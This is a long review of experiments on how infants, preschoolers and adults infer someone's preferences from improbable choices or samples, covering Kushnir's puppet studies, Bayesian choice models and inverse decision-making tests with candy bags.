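In *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization*, Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2010) found that 15-month-olds consider both the sample and how it was drawn when they decide whether other objects share a property. Gweon's thesis, *Learning in the Social Context* (2012), reports that the infants' inferences matched a Bayesian model's quantitative predictions and appeared to vary by degree with the probability of the sample.

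Baillargeon and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that infants infer a person's preference from the toys she draws. But Gweon's infants were judging what objects do, and Xu and Denison's already knew the person's preference. Wellman and colleagues tested whether 10-month-olds infer an unknown preference from an improbable sample, and Kushnir tested the same inference in toddlers.

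## Picking scarce toys: experiments with toddlers and preschoolers, 2010 to 2016

Kushnir and colleagues tested whether preschoolers consider both the alternatives in a box and how unlikely a draw is when they judge what a puppet likes. Their first experiment had 72 participants, half aged three and half aged four.

### Squirrel and the box of toys

Each child met a puppet called Squirrel and saw a box of toys. The box held only red discs for a third of the children, equal numbers of red discs and blue flowers for another third, and 18% discs and 82% flowers for the rest. Squirrel looked into the box, took out five discs and played with them happily. The experimenter then set out a disc, a flower and a yellow cylinder, and asked the child which one Squirrel liked.

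Every child did this twice, with different toys the second time, so each child could make up to two offers of the kind Squirrel had taken. Guessing among three toys would produce an average of 0.67 such offers. Lucas and colleagues report averages of 1.67 for the 18% box, 1.29 for the 50% box and 0.96 for the 100% box. If each group had 24 children, those averages correspond to 40, 31 and 23 offers out of 48. The 100% group offered the kind Squirrel had taken more often than guessing would predict, but not reliably so.

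Squirrel took a disc every time, spent a while with the discs, and looked pleased. Besides the contents of the box, these cues could also have led a child to conclude that he liked discs. All three groups saw the same amount of each cue, so none of them can explain why the groups answered differently. *Young Children Use Statistical Sampling to Infer the Preferences of Other People* reports that none of these cues by itself led children to infer a preference.

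Squirrel's pleasure had little influence on the children in the 100% group. This is reasonable because a preference is comparative, and these children had seen only how he reacted to discs. He might have enjoyed a flower just as much.

The yellow cylinder helps to show whether children thought Squirrel liked discs or only disliked flowers. A child who thought he only disliked flowers would have had no reason to offer him a disc rather than a cylinder, and would have offered the disc about half the time. The children who saw the 18% box offered the disc 83% of the time, so most of them seem to have thought that he liked discs. The 50% group offered it 65% of the time, which is less clear evidence.

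People can also draw a non-random sample for reasons unrelated to taste. To adapt an example from Gweon (2010), someone might collect evergreen needles only from low-hanging branches because they are easy to reach, and so end up with an unrepresentative sample. Squirrel could likewise have been tidying the discs away or following instructions. Nothing in the scene suggested either, and the experimenter's question assumed that he liked one of the toys. The experiment therefore shows which toy children name when asked which one he likes, but not that a preference would have been the first explanation they thought of.

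The three boxes also test two abilities. To tell the 100% box from the others, a child only needs to see whether Squirrel could have taken something else. To tell the 18% box from the 50% box, she needs some sense of quantity, because both boxes held an alternative. In *Understanding the Uncertainties*, a review of how children represent probability, Liu and Su (2026) conclude that people rely both on reasoning about what is possible and on processing numbers. A child could have the first ability without much of the second, and would then treat the 18% and 50% boxes alike.

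### Toddlers and the common toy

The second experiment tested quantity more directly. Toddlers of about 20 months watched an adult take five toys of one kind from a box that held two kinds. The kind the adult took made up 18% of the box for some toddlers and 82% for others. Balakrishnan (2012), in *Five-Year-Old Children Integrate Jointly Across Probabilistic and Social Domains When Inferring Preferences*, explains that Kushnir and colleagues replaced the puppet with a person to make the emotions easier to see, and simplified the procedure so that toddlers had less to remember.

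The adult played happily with the toys in both cases. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Preschoolers Use Statistics to Understand Others*, the toddlers inferred a preference only when she had taken the scarce kind.

Balakrishnan gives the ratio of scarce to common toys as 7 to 31. If the box held 38 toys, the adult who took scarce toys removed five of the seven. Someone drawing five toys blindly would get five scarce ones about once in 24,000 attempts and five common ones about a third of the time.

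This is a better test of scarcity than the comparison between the 18% and 100% boxes, because the adult always had an alternative. A toddler who considered only whether the adult could have taken another kind of toy would have responded the same way to both draws. The toddlers apparently also considered how many toys of each kind there were.

The children may not have used the proportion, however. The scarce toys were a small share of the box, but they were also few in number, and noticing that the chooser kept picking the kind with few toys would be enough to produce the result. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would need boxes with the same number of scarce toys and different numbers of common ones.

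The toddlers may also have been wrong to learn nothing from the 82% box. The adult could see the scarce toys and passed them over five times, and scarcity would not affect an indifferent chooser who picked a kind at random before picking a toy. The toddlers' response makes sense if they assumed that someone who didn't care would take whatever was easiest to reach, and so would mostly take the common kind.

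A simpler explanation is that toddlers hand over scarce toys because scarce things catch their attention, regardless of what they think the adult prefers. The experiment doesn't rule this out, because the toy the adult seemed to prefer was also the one that stood out. Later experiments provide some evidence against it.

### Would children accept a taste unlike their own?

The toys in these experiments were about equally attractive, so a child could suppose that Squirrel liked discs without going against their own preference. Attributing a preference to someone is harder when it conflicts with your own. Research on this starts with Repacholi and Gopnik's 1997 broccoli study, described earlier, in which 18-month-olds mostly offered the actor the broccoli she had enjoyed, while 14-month-olds mostly offered her the crackers they liked themselves.

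In a second condition, the actor liked the crackers and disliked the broccoli, as the children did. The two age groups did about equally well, with 72% of the younger children's offers and 76% of the older children's matching what she liked. The 14-month-olds therefore probably understood the request and were willing to give up a cracker. They had trouble only when her taste differed from theirs. *Learning to reason about desires* (Doan, Denison and colleagues, 2015), which tried to train infants in this kind of reasoning, describes the change between 14 and 18 months as a significant conceptual shift.

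Repacholi and Gopnik's actor openly showed pleasure at one food and disgust at the other. In 2011 Lili Ma and Fei Xu asked whether toddlers could infer a preference they didn't share from the way someone sampled toys. They used one kind of toy that children found interesting and one that children found boring, and the children watched someone repeatedly take the boring kind. Ryerson University's *Informal statistical inference*, a page about Ma's research, lists the three situations they compared: a non-random draw, a draw that could have been random, and a draw from a box with no alternative.

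The two-year-olds tended to take the non-random draw as a sign that the person's preference differed from their own. In the other two situations, they kept assuming that she would like what they liked.

The design shows what the children believed at the start, which Squirrel's discs and flowers could not do. If a draw has a likelihood ratio of 1, observers should keep the belief they already had, and the two-year-olds who saw a box full of boring toys did so. They did not conclude that the person disliked the boring toy or become unsure which toy she wanted. They also can't have been just copying her, because she took boring toys from that box too, and copying would have led them to hand her another one.

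The 16-month-olds showed a similar but weaker pattern, and Ma and Xu concluded that between 16 months and two years, children begin to be able to learn from sampling that tastes differ. Some of the younger children may have drawn the inference but been unable to act on it, since they had to resist offering the toy they found exciting themselves. Others may have thought that even an improbable draw did not outweigh the appeal of the interesting toy.

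The ages fit the broccoli study quite well, since 16 months falls between the ages at which children failed and passed that task. But the tasks differ in so many ways that the match may be a coincidence. For example, a taster's face gives direct evidence of what she feels, while toys drawn from a box give only indirect evidence, which an observer can't use without comparing the draw with the contents of the box.

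### Ten-month-olds

Ten-month-olds are too young for a test that requires them to hand over the right toy, so Wellman, Kushnir and colleagues (2016) measured looking times in *Infants Use Statistical Sampling to Understand the Psychological World*. They concluded that 10-month-olds pay attention to statistical information when trying to understand people, and "plausibly" infer a hidden cause when someone's behaviour violates physical probability.

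The cautious wording is appropriate because, as with Woodward's reaching hand, longer looking may mean only that a baby has attributed a goal to the person. Two-year-olds who hand over a toy they find boring show more, because they act on a belief about what somebody else would like. More narrowly, the looking times suggest that sensitivity to improbable draws begins well before children can follow a question about what somebody likes.

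### From one person's taste to everyone's

If Squirrel likes discs, a child might conclude that other puppets like them too, or that discs are good toys. The infants described earlier did not draw this kind of conclusion. *Do Great Minds Prefer Alike?* likewise reports that 13-month-olds "generalize personal preferences across objects of like kind but not across people".

In *When Choices Are Not Personal* (2015), Diesendruck, Salzer and colleagues tested when preschoolers would expect others to share a demonstrator's preference. One or two demonstrators took toys of a kind that made up 18%, 50% or 100% of those available. Children who saw one demonstrator treated the choice as a sign of only that demonstrator's taste. When two demonstrators made the same choice, children expected other agents of the same kind to share the preference, but they expected this of a different kind of agent only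 if the chosen toys made up 18% of those available.

The reasoning behind the last result is sound. Suppose a quarter of agents prefer discs if tastes are personal, and all of them do if discs are simply better toys. Seeing one agent who clearly prefers discs multiplies the odds that discs are better, rather than that tastes are personal, by four. Seeing two multiplies those odds by 16. But the observer has to be confident that both agents prefer discs, and the 18% box gives the best evidence that they do.

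It is less obvious why children generalised to the demonstrators' own kind. They seem to have done so even when the choices were consistent with random sampling, although two puppets that take discs from a box of discs have revealed no preference between discs and flowers. Perhaps the children thought they were learning a custom rather than a preference. If everyone in a group does the same thing, a newcomer will probably do it too, regardless of personal preference.

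Children who had watched a single demonstrator offered the scarce toy selectively, depending on who would receive it. This also counts against the idea that children offer scarce toys because scarce toys attract them, since a child who found the scarce toy irresistible would presumably offer it to anybody.

Two-year-olds also use their agreement with another person to decide when to trust that person's taste. Fawcett and Markson (2010) had two actors react to toys, each liking her own and disliking the other's. One actor's toys were more interesting, so the child usually agreed with her. Both actors then looked into closed containers, and each announced that she had found her favourite toy. According to Lucas and colleagues, a child who had agreed with an actor about toys was more likely to trust her taste in a new toy than in a new food. The child apparently treated shared taste as specific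 to a category.

By four or five, children can also reason from the group to the individual. In *Preschoolers use minimal statistical information about social groups to infer the preferences*, Vélez and Gweon report that preschoolers and adults readily inferred a new person's preferences from a little statistical evidence about that person's group. An observer who knows what most members of a group like starts with a belief about what each new member likes, and needs stronger evidence from that member's own choices to abandon it.

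### Replications and failures

Diesendruck and colleagues also repeated the original test by having children judge what the demonstrator himself liked. The contents of the box did not have the effect that Kushnir and colleagues had found. Diesendruck's team suspected a change in procedure. A single demonstrator had made the same choice twice in a row, so children had seen him take ten toys instead of five.

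To find out, they tested another 50 three- and four-year-olds with one demonstrator who chose once. The table gives the average number of times out of two that children offered the chosen toy in the original experiment and in this follow-up. Guessing would again produce an average of 0.67.

| Share of the box | Kushnir and colleagues | Diesendruck and colleagues' follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 1.67 | 1.22 |
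| 50% | 1.29 | 0.63 |
| 100% | 0.96 | 0.88 |

The follow-up confirmed the main result. Children who saw the 18% box offered the chosen toy significantly more often than the other two groups did, and only they did so more often than chance. But the effect was smaller, and the steady increase from 100% through 50% to 18% disappeared. Children who saw the 50% box performed at chance, although a blind draw from that box would seldom produce five toys of one kind. With 16 to 18 children in each group, the averages are too imprecise to show whether the original 50% result was a fluke. The evidence that children respond to an extremely unlikely draw is stronger than the evidence that their confidence rises steadily as the draw becomes less likely.

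The follow-up was also not fully independent, because Kushnir and Xu co-wrote it. Xu worked on the experiment with boring toys too, and both worked on the one with 10-month-olds.

Balakrishnan's undergraduate study at Berkeley added emotional reactions to the sampling evidence. An armadillo puppet called Andy rummaged in a clear jar with the same 7 to 31 ratio and pulled out five toys, either all scarce or all common. After each one he exclaimed "yay!" or "yuck!". The 64 children, aged three to five, then had to give Andy the toy he liked. If children were merely drawn to scarce toys, Andy's disgust should not have affected which toy they gave him.

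Balakrishnan concluded that the children took both cues into account. The overall difference between joy and disgust was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), but the test was poorly suited to the question. It classified each offer as the jar's common toy, its scarce toy or a third toy, and pooled the two jars. Joy should lead children to offer the scarce toy if Andy had drawn scarce ones and the common toy if he had drawn common ones, so even a strong effect would largely cancel out in the pooled figures. The study had only 16 children in each condition, which Balakrishnan acknowledged was too few to test properly how the two cues interact.

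The most serious qualification is that children's inferences can depend on how an experimenter describes the choices. *Verbal framing of statistical evidence drives children's preference inferences* (Garvin and Woodward, 2015) varied how an experimenter described a person's non-random choices to preschoolers. The children inferred a preference only when the description put the choices in the context of what the person liked, not when it presented the same behaviour simply as an action or even as an intentional choice.

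The children who watched Squirrel heard the same question whichever box they had seen, so its wording cannot explain why their answers differed between boxes. But the wording may have helped them interpret the draw. A child can infer from an improbable sample that something other than chance was at work, but may need help to see that it was a preference. If the results with 10-month-olds do reflect preferences, some version of the inference must be possible without that help, because infants of that age would understand little of what an experimenter said.

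In *Verbal framing and statistical patterns influence children's attributions*, Peretz-Lange and Muentener (2021) varied both the wording and the pattern of behaviour for four- and six-year-olds, and asked about causes in general. Both changes affected how far children attributed behaviour to the situation, but not how far they attributed it to the person. Children may give up explanations based on circumstances more readily than those based on personality. The result may instead reflect the task, since "why did she do that?" is a much more open question than "which toy does he like?"

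Peretz-Lange and Muentener also note that adults in Western cultures explain behaviour by personal causes more readily than by situational ones. Children who grow up among such adults might be unusually quick to infer a preference when someone picks out a few toys. None of the toy-box experiments described here compared children from different cultures, so they cannot show whether this is true.

Other research raises doubts about whether young children understand proportions at all. Placi (2020) tested 12-month-olds and three- and four-year-olds on random draws from jars that held items they liked and items they liked less. Neither age group used the proportions in the jars to estimate what a draw would produce. The infants also failed a control task, so their results are hard to interpret. The preschoolers were the same age as the children who had watched Squirrel, and their failure agreed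 with earlier findings.

The two results are compatible if explaining a draw is easier than predicting one. The children in Placi's study had to work out what would probably come out of a jar. The children watching Squirrel had already seen five toys come out and only needed to notice that these didn't match what was left. A more recent study, *Investigating Sensitivity to Shared Information and Personal Experience*, supports this explanation. Children who saw toys taken from a jar could correctly infer which jar they came from. They had more trouble when the toys were out of sight and they had to work out from other people's statements what those people had probably drawn.

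### Five toys, not one

In all the sampling experiments with Squirrel's box, children saw a series of choices, which limits what the results reveal about a single improbable choice. A blind draw from the 18% box produces a disc nearly a fifth of the time, so taking one disc would not have been very improbable. Squirrel's behaviour was so unlikely because he took five discs in a row.

Repetition and scarcity also reinforce each other. A blind draw of one disc is a bit less than three times as likely from a 50% box as from an 18% box, but a blind draw of five discs in a row is more than 160 times as likely. A child who sees no difference between the boxes after one draw might see an obvious difference after five.

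*Young children integrate current observations, priors and agent information* (2019) describes how a child's expectations might change during such a series. The researchers measured children's pupils, which widen when something surprises them, as someone drew four balls of one colour and then a ball of the other. If a child assumes at first that the draws are random, the first few balls of the scarce colour should surprise her. After several in a row, she should decide that the person has a bias towards that colour and stop being surprised. The fifth ball should then surprise her a great deal, even though it is of the common colour.

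More repetition does not always make scarcity matter more to children, however. Diesendruck and colleagues suggested that ten picks had weakened the effect of the box. This may be because ten discs in a row are very unlikely even from a 50% box, where a blind draw would produce them about once in a thousand attempts. Once a child is convinced that the picks were deliberate, a box with fewer discs can hardly change her answer. This would not explain a stronger inference from the 100% box, where drawing ten discs is as certain as drawing one. A child who concluded from that box that the demonstrator liked discs would have had to rely on something else, such as his persistence in going back for more.

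## A probabilistic model of the child's inference, 2008 to 2015

Kushnir and colleagues showed that the contents of the box affect what children conclude, but their explanation did not predict by how much. They had already presented the results at a conference in 2008, and that same year Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, in *A rational model of preference learning and choice prediction by children*, calculated what an ideal observer should conclude from Squirrel's five discs and compared the answer with the children's offers. For the calculation, they borrowed the mixed multinomial logit from economists, who had long used it to estimate what consumers value from the cars, refrigerators and telephone services they buy. The model grew out of work for which Daniel McFadden won a Nobel prize.

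### From tastes to choices and back

The calculation begins with the chooser. Under the Luce choice rule, the probability that someone takes an option is proportional to the exponential of its utility. If there are J options with utilities u₁ to u_J, the probability of taking option i is

exp(uᵢ) / [exp(u₁) + exp(u₂) + … + exp(u_J)]

When one of two toys is worth two units more than the other, the model's probability of choosing the better toy is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1), or 88%. The 7.39 is e², and it can serve as a weight for how strongly the better toy attracts the chooser.

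The Luce rule, under which people take the worse toy 12% of the time, can describe careless people, but Lucas and colleagues explain in their 2014 paper that it also fits people who always take what they value most. Part of that value comes from things an observer can't see, such as a mood or a memory. If these hidden contributions follow a bell-shaped curve called the Gumbel distribution, these people's choices will appear to an observer to follow the Luce rule.

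An option's utility is the sum of the utilities of its features. The utility of a red disc, for example, is how much the chooser likes red things plus how much she likes discs. An observer can therefore predict preferences for objects that nobody has chosen yet. If someone takes a red ball, a red car and a red cup, the observer should expect her to like a red hat, and Lucas and colleagues predicted that children would make this inference. For simplicity, they gave each kind of toy in the toy box a single feature of its own, so a liking for discs implied nothing about flowers or cylinders.

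The observer also needs some belief about Squirrel's tastes before he picks anything. Lucas and colleagues used a normal distribution centred on zero for his liking of each feature, so Squirrel is as likely to dislike discs as to like them, and mild tastes are more common than strong ones. They set the variance, the model's only adjustable number, at 2, which means that about one chooser in six would value discs at least two units more than flowers.

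By Bayes' rule, the probability of a set of tastes, given the five discs, is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability that someone with those tastes would take five discs. Lucas and colleagues approximated these probabilities by drawing a million sets of tastes from the prior and weighting each one by how probable it made Squirrel's picks. If the box held mostly flowers, a preference for flowers gets almost no weight, because a Squirrel with that preference would hardly ever have taken five discs.

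The last step predicts which toy the child will offer Squirrel. Given a disc, a flower and a cylinder, she works out how often Squirrel would take each, averaging over all the tastes he might have. Lucas and colleagues assumed that children match these frequencies, so if Squirrel would take the disc 73% of the time, 73% of the children's offers should be discs. This assumption matters because if every child offered the toy Squirrel was most likely to want, the model would predict only discs for both the 18% and the 50% box.

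### Seven discs among 38 toys

In the model, the box holds 38 toys, and in the 18% condition seven of them are discs. Let p be the share of discs and w the weight of a disc for someone who likes discs, with each flower weighing 1. She takes a disc with probability pw / (pw + 1 − p), whereas someone indifferent takes one with probability p. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio for a single pick:

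w / (pw + 1 − p)

The table applies this formula to a disc-lover with a weight of 7.39. The next two columns use the full range of tastes, with a variance of 2, instead of assuming that Squirrel must be either this disc-lover or indifferent. The last column shows what the children did.

| Discs in the box | Ratio, one disc | Ratio, five discs | Average estimate of how much more he values discs than flowers | Predicted disc offers | Children's disc offers |
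|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 38 | 3.39 | about 450 | 3.4 units | 73% | 83% |
| 19 of 38 | 1.76 | 17 | 2.4 units | 63% | 65% |
| 38 of 38 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 33% | 48% |

These figures treat every pick as a choice from a full box. If Squirrel kept the discs he took, discs would make up a smaller share of the box after each pick, and the ratio for five discs from the first box would be about 970.

The ratio for one pick can never exceed w, however scarce the discs are. Suppose the toys are one disc and 999 flowers. An indifferent person takes the disc once in 1,000 tries. Under the Luce rule, someone with a weight of 7.39 also takes it rarely, about seven times in 1,000, because she might pick any of the flowers instead. The ratio is therefore only 7.3, compared with 1.76 when the same person chooses between one disc and one flower.

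The maximum possible ratio is higher for a stronger preference. If discs are worth six units more than flowers, the weight is about 400, and taking the single disc gives a ratio of nearly 290. Picking a very scarce toy is therefore stronger evidence for a strong preference than for a mild one, which is why the average estimate in the table rises from 2.4 to 3.4 units as the discs become scarcer.

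This all assumes that each of the 38 toys has its own chance of being chosen, which is questionable when the flowers are identical. If the person instead picks a kind of toy first, the ratio stays at 1.76 in either mixed box.

### The fit, and the box with only discs

The model's predictions correlated with the children's offers at r = 0.93, and the fit was nearly the same for any variance above 1. The high correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because there were only three boxes and almost any theory in which children offer more discs as discs become scarcer would produce one. The result does show that the children's answers were roughly what a sensible observer would give, and that Lucas and colleagues didn't have to tune the model carefully to get this fit.

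The model's predictions differed most conspicuously from the children's choices when the box held only discs. Squirrel's picks from that box carry no information about preference, so the model predicts that children will offer each of the three toys a third of the time, but they offered the disc nearly half the time. Lucas and colleagues suggested that the children had considered that Squirrel could have done something other than take toys.

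To test the idea, they added one unseen alternative to each of Squirrel's choices. The correlation rose to 0.95 and the total squared error fell from 0.076 to 0.05. The improvement comes mainly from ruling out dislike. With 38 discs and one alternative, even an indifferent Squirrel would take five discs in a row 88% of the time, so taking five is hardly evidence that he likes them. But if he valued the alternative four units more than a disc, he would take five discs only about 1% of the time. An observer who sees him take five can therefore conclude that he probably doesn't hate discs, while she has no such evidence about flowers or cylinders.

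Lucas and colleagues spelled out a prediction of this explanation in 2014. Children should lean towards the disc when they think Squirrel was free to stop, but not when he clearly had to take something.

However, both the original tendency and the similar one in the follow-up by Diesendruck's team may be due to chance, since neither was statistically significant. Two small tendencies in the same direction justify little more than running the experiment with the forced puppet.

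Lucas and colleagues also applied their model to a task it wasn't built for, which is a better test. They used the experiment in which two actors each said they liked a hidden toy, and the child had to choose between the containers. The child had to infer the actors' tastes from their reactions, then use those tastes to infer what the hidden toys might be like. The model's predictions correlated with the children's choices at 0.88.

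The children were less evenly divided than the model predicted. Lucas and colleagues suggested that one actor's toys were simply more attractive, which a prior centred on zero does not allow for. To apply the model here, they also had to assume, among other things, that "my favourite" means the best toy of its kind that the actor could imagine. A simple association between the agreeable actor and good toys would not have produced the children's choices, because they showed no bias towards the agreeable actor's hidden toys when both actors disliked what they had.

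### Detecting a preference and measuring it

Kushnir's team explained the toy-box results more simply. *Young Children Use Statistical Sampling to Infer the Preferences of Other People* describes the cue as "a violation of random sampling". On this account, a child notices that someone drawing at random from a box of mostly flowers would be unlikely to get five discs, and concludes that Squirrel likes discs. The child infers only whether Squirrel likes discs, while in the model of Lucas and colleagues the child estimates how much he likes them.

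The averages from the toy box can't show which is right. Children offered the disc 65% of the time after seeing the 50% box. Every child may have been moderately confident, but the figure would be the same if just under half of them had detected a preference and always offered the disc, while the rest guessed.

Hu and colleagues therefore tested whether children notice how strong a preference is. Thirty-one children, with an average age of about four and a half, watched a puppet called Duckie choose between pairs of toys. He took toy A all five times he was offered A and C, and toy B seven of the ten times he was offered B and C. The experimenter then asked the children whether Duckie liked A or B more, a pair he had never been offered.

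Twenty-five of the 31 children, or 81%, said A. He had taken B more often, so they weren't just counting how often he had taken each toy. The 2014 paper by Lucas and colleagues gives the figure as 86%, from an unpublished version of the study. Both papers describe a sample of 31, but no whole number out of 31 comes to 86%, so the published count is more reliable. A caption in the 2014 paper also swaps the two toys, giving B the perfect record, although the main text is correct.

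The children then compared each toy with a new one, D, that Duckie had never been offered. They thought he would prefer A to D in 77% of cases, B to D in 61% and C to D in 39%. One would expect this order if the children had estimated how much he liked each toy.

A child could still have reached the right answer by noticing that Duckie always took A and only sometimes took B. In a second experiment with 35 children, Duckie sometimes passed up A too, taking it five times out of six and taking B seven times out of eleven. This time 69% of the children chose A, fewer than before but more than chance.

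Hu and colleagues note that they could not rule out another possibility, that children kept track of how often Duckie rejected each toy. In the first experiment, he never passed over A, but he passed over B three times and C twelve times. Ranking the toys from least to most rejected gives the same order as ranking them from most to least consistently chosen.

The yes-or-no explanation could also account for these results. If Duckie didn't care which toy he got, he would have about a 3% chance of taking A all five times, but about a 17% chance of taking B seven or more times out of ten. A child who only detects departures from chance could notice one for A but not for B, and so choose A. In the second experiment the figures were 11% and 27%, which again favour A.

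Lucas and colleagues had described a stricter test in 2008, in which the weaker preference comes with so much evidence that a child who only looks for non-random choices would favour the wrong toy. This would happen if Duckie took B 21 times out of 30, because an indifferent puppet would take B at least that often only 2% of the time. His choices of B would then differ from chance slightly more clearly than his choices of A, but he would still choose A more consistently. Thirty trials is a lot for a four-year-old, which may be why Hu and colleagues used ten.

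Their results are therefore good evidence that preschoolers consider more than how often someone takes a toy, and weaker evidence that they measure preferences on a scale. Individual children's answers support the same conclusion. Four of the eight possible patterns of answers about toy D were compatible with ranking A above B above C. In the first experiment, 20 of the 31 children gave one of these four patterns, which is not reliably more than chance. In the second, 26 of the 35 did.

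### Why a rational infant might think tastes are shared

The model also has to explain why 14-month-olds in the broccoli experiment, if they can learn from evidence, offer crackers to someone who has just shown disgust at them. Lucas and colleagues answer that the infants may be reasoning well from limited experience.

They compare two theories that an infant might hold. In the simpler theory everybody has the same tastes, and in the more flexible one each person has her own. The flexible theory can fit any pattern of likes and dislikes, so it gives each pattern a lower probability in advance. When people mostly agree, the simpler theory gives their choices a higher probability, so Bayes' rule favours it. Statisticians call this effect the Bayesian Occam's razor.

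Suppose an infant repeatedly sees two people choose from the same pair of foods, with a new pair each time, and that people take the food they like better 88% of the time. The two people will take the same food 79% of the time if tastes are shared, compared with 50% if tastes are independent. Each agreement therefore favours shared tastes by a factor of 1.58, and each disagreement favours individual tastes by a factor of 2.38.

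After ten comparisons with four disagreements, the evidence favours individual tastes by only 2 to 1, so an infant who began 90% sure that tastes are shared would still think so. After 100 comparisons with 40 disagreements, the same proportion, the evidence is about 1,400 to 1 and she should have changed her mind.

Lucas and colleagues simulated an infant who sees her own food choices and those of a parent and a sibling, with ten times as many of her own as of either relative's. With little experience, the simpler theory dominated, and the infant expected the actor to want crackers. With more experience, she expected the actor to want broccoli.

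When they gave the two theories equal prior probability, however, the simulation also predicted that offers of crackers would first rise and then fall. The data showed no such rise, though an experiment with only two age groups could hardly have revealed one. Giving the simpler theory a prior probability of 90% brought the predictions closer to the children's choices. They had also picked the foods' features and the family's tastes by hand. The simulation therefore shows that a rational learner could go through this shift, but not that accumulated evidence causes it in infants.

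The shift is also based on less data than the percentages suggest. Repacholi and Gopnik (1997), in *Early Reasoning About Desires*, report that 68% of their 14-month-olds offered the actor no food. When she liked broccoli, 81% gave her nothing. The finding that the younger infants mostly offered crackers in this condition is based on the eight who gave her food, seven of whom offered crackers.

Other infants may have been puzzled by someone who liked broccoli, as Repacholi and Gopnik suggest, and held back because they had begun to doubt that everyone wants the same thing. That would fit a gradual change of theory, and would also mean that the infants who did respond were an unusual group.

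If disagreements drive the change, children who see more of them should change earlier. Repacholi and Gopnik found that toddlers with siblings did no better than those without. This counts slightly against the idea, but few of the children had siblings, and nobody measured how often their families disagreed.

Two other experiments provide more direct support. In the study with boring and interesting toys, 16-month-olds offered the boring toy 44% of the time if the actor had picked it six times from a box of mostly interesting toys, and 9% of the time if the box had held only boring toys. Lucas and colleagues had expected infants in the middle of the shift to respond to the strength of the evidence like this.

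Doan and colleagues tried to induce the shift in 40 infants aged 14 to 17 months who had failed the broccoli task. The infants watched two experimenters react to toys and foods. Half saw the experimenters like different toys, and half saw them like the same ones. Immediately afterwards, 7 of the 20 infants in each group gave the experimenter the food she liked. The next day, 15 of the 20 who had seen different toy preferences did so, compared with 7 of the 20 who had seen matching ones.

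The infants might merely have learned to offer the food they liked less. To check this, Doan and colleagues trained another 20 infants with disagreeing experimenters and then tested them with someone who shared their taste. Only seven offered the food they liked less, so most had not learned that rule.

Doan and colleagues had not predicted the delay, and suggest that the infants needed either one more example, which the first test provided, or a night's sleep. They also acknowledge that the groups were small and the result needs replicating. The experiment is still the best evidence for the model's explanation, because the groups had the same amount of practice and differed in whether they had seen people disagree.

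It is less certain what the infants believed before the training. Hobbs and Spelke (2015) note that the evidence conflicts on when children understand other people's desires. In looking-time experiments, infants of about nine months don't expect a second person to make the same choices as the first, although they should if they think everyone has the same tastes. Perhaps 14-month-olds know that tastes can differ but find it hard to act on this when the other person likes something the infants find unpleasant.

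### What the model claims about children's thinking

The model draws a million possible sets of preferences from a normal distribution, but children need not do the same. Lucas and colleagues wrote that their analysis did not commit them to any particular mental procedure. They claimed that whatever children do solves the problem well. The model could therefore fit children's answers well even if they use a crude shortcut, such as the one Kushnir's team proposed. A child who only checks whether Squirrel's handful looks like the rest of the box will give much the same answers as the model, at least for these three boxes.

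The model assumes children believe that preferences are fairly stable, vary in strength, and apply to kinds or features of things as well as to single objects. It also assumes they understand that someone may take one toy partly because she dislikes the other. A child who lacked one of these beliefs should depart from the model in a recognisable way. For instance, a child who thought preferences were all or nothing should judge that Duckie likes his two toys equally once she was sure that he preferred each of them to C.

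Even as a standard of rationality, the model depends on how people really choose, and the Luce rule isn't the only possible account of that. In 2014 Lucas and colleagues also tried elimination by aspects, a rule the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in 1972, in which a chooser picks a feature she wants and discards every option without it. A simple version failed to reproduce many of the children's basic results. A version with numerous hidden features and preferences did reproduce them, but it still fit worse than the simpler Luce rule.

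## Is the most improbable choice the most informative? Tests with adults, 2011 to 2017

A child who notices only that a draw is improbable will answer questions about the three toy boxes much as the model of Lucas and colleagues predicts. Adults can judge dozens of choices in one sitting, including choices for which the model's predictions differ from judgments based on improbability alone.

Jern and colleagues asked 85 students at Carnegie Mellon University to put 47 choices in order. Jern, Lucas and Kemp first reported the results in 2011 in *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, where they described the task as a benchmark for rival theories. The fuller analysis followed in 2017.

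Each card showed one or more bags of candy and marked the bag someone had chosen, which always contained a particular candy, X. The students sorted the cards from the weakest to the strongest evidence that the person liked X, and could rank cards equally. For 42 of the students, the cards showed sets of electric shocks to different parts of the body instead of bags of candy, and the students judged how well the person tolerated shock X.

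The cards covered every distinct choice among up to five kinds of candy, within a few restrictions. No bag held two candies of the same kind, and no two bags on a card were identical. On one card the person took a bag with only X and left a bag of A, B, C and D. On another she took a bag of X, A, B and C and left a bag with only D. The cards did not show which candies most people like.

### Four measures of the evidence

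Jern and colleagues call their explanation inverse decision-making. An observer starts with a model of how people choose and uses Bayes' rule to infer someone's preferences from their choice. Jern and colleagues' model used the Luce choice rule, as Lucas and colleagues had for Squirrel, and took the utility of a bag to be the sum of the utilities of its candies.

To predict a ranking, they also needed a single number for each card, and they compared four candidates:

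- **Expected utility** is the observer's average estimate, after seeing the choice, of how much the person values X.
- **Probability of being best** is the probability, after seeing the choice, that the person likes X at least as much as every other candy.
- **Likelihood** is how probable the choice would be if X were the person's favourite.
- **Improbability** is one divided by the marginal likelihood, which is how probable the choice was, averaged over everything the person might have preferred.

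Bayes' rule connects the last three:

P(X is best, given the choice) = P(X is best) × likelihood × improbability

The full calculation therefore uses both likelihood and improbability. An observer who uses only likelihood overlooks that people with other tastes might have chosen the same bag. Anyone who treats a violation of random sampling as a sign of preference risks the opposite mistake of relying only on improbability, without checking whether a liking for X would explain the choice.

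In a small example from the 2017 paper, every candy is worth either 1 or 2 units to the person, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. Suppose she takes X when the only other bag holds A. People who value X at 2 do this 64% of the time and people who value it at 1 do it 41% of the time, so the probability that she values X at 2 rises from 40% to 51%. If a third bag holds B, the figures fall to 46% and 25%, but the ratio between them is larger, so the probability rises to 56%.

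| Choice | Expected utility of X | Probability X is best | Likelihood | Improbability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, leaving A | 1.51 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 2.00 |
| X, leaving A and B in separate bags | 1.56 | 0.77 | 0.42 | 3.00 |
| X with A, leaving B | 1.45 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 1.30 |
| X with A, leaving X with B | 1.40 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

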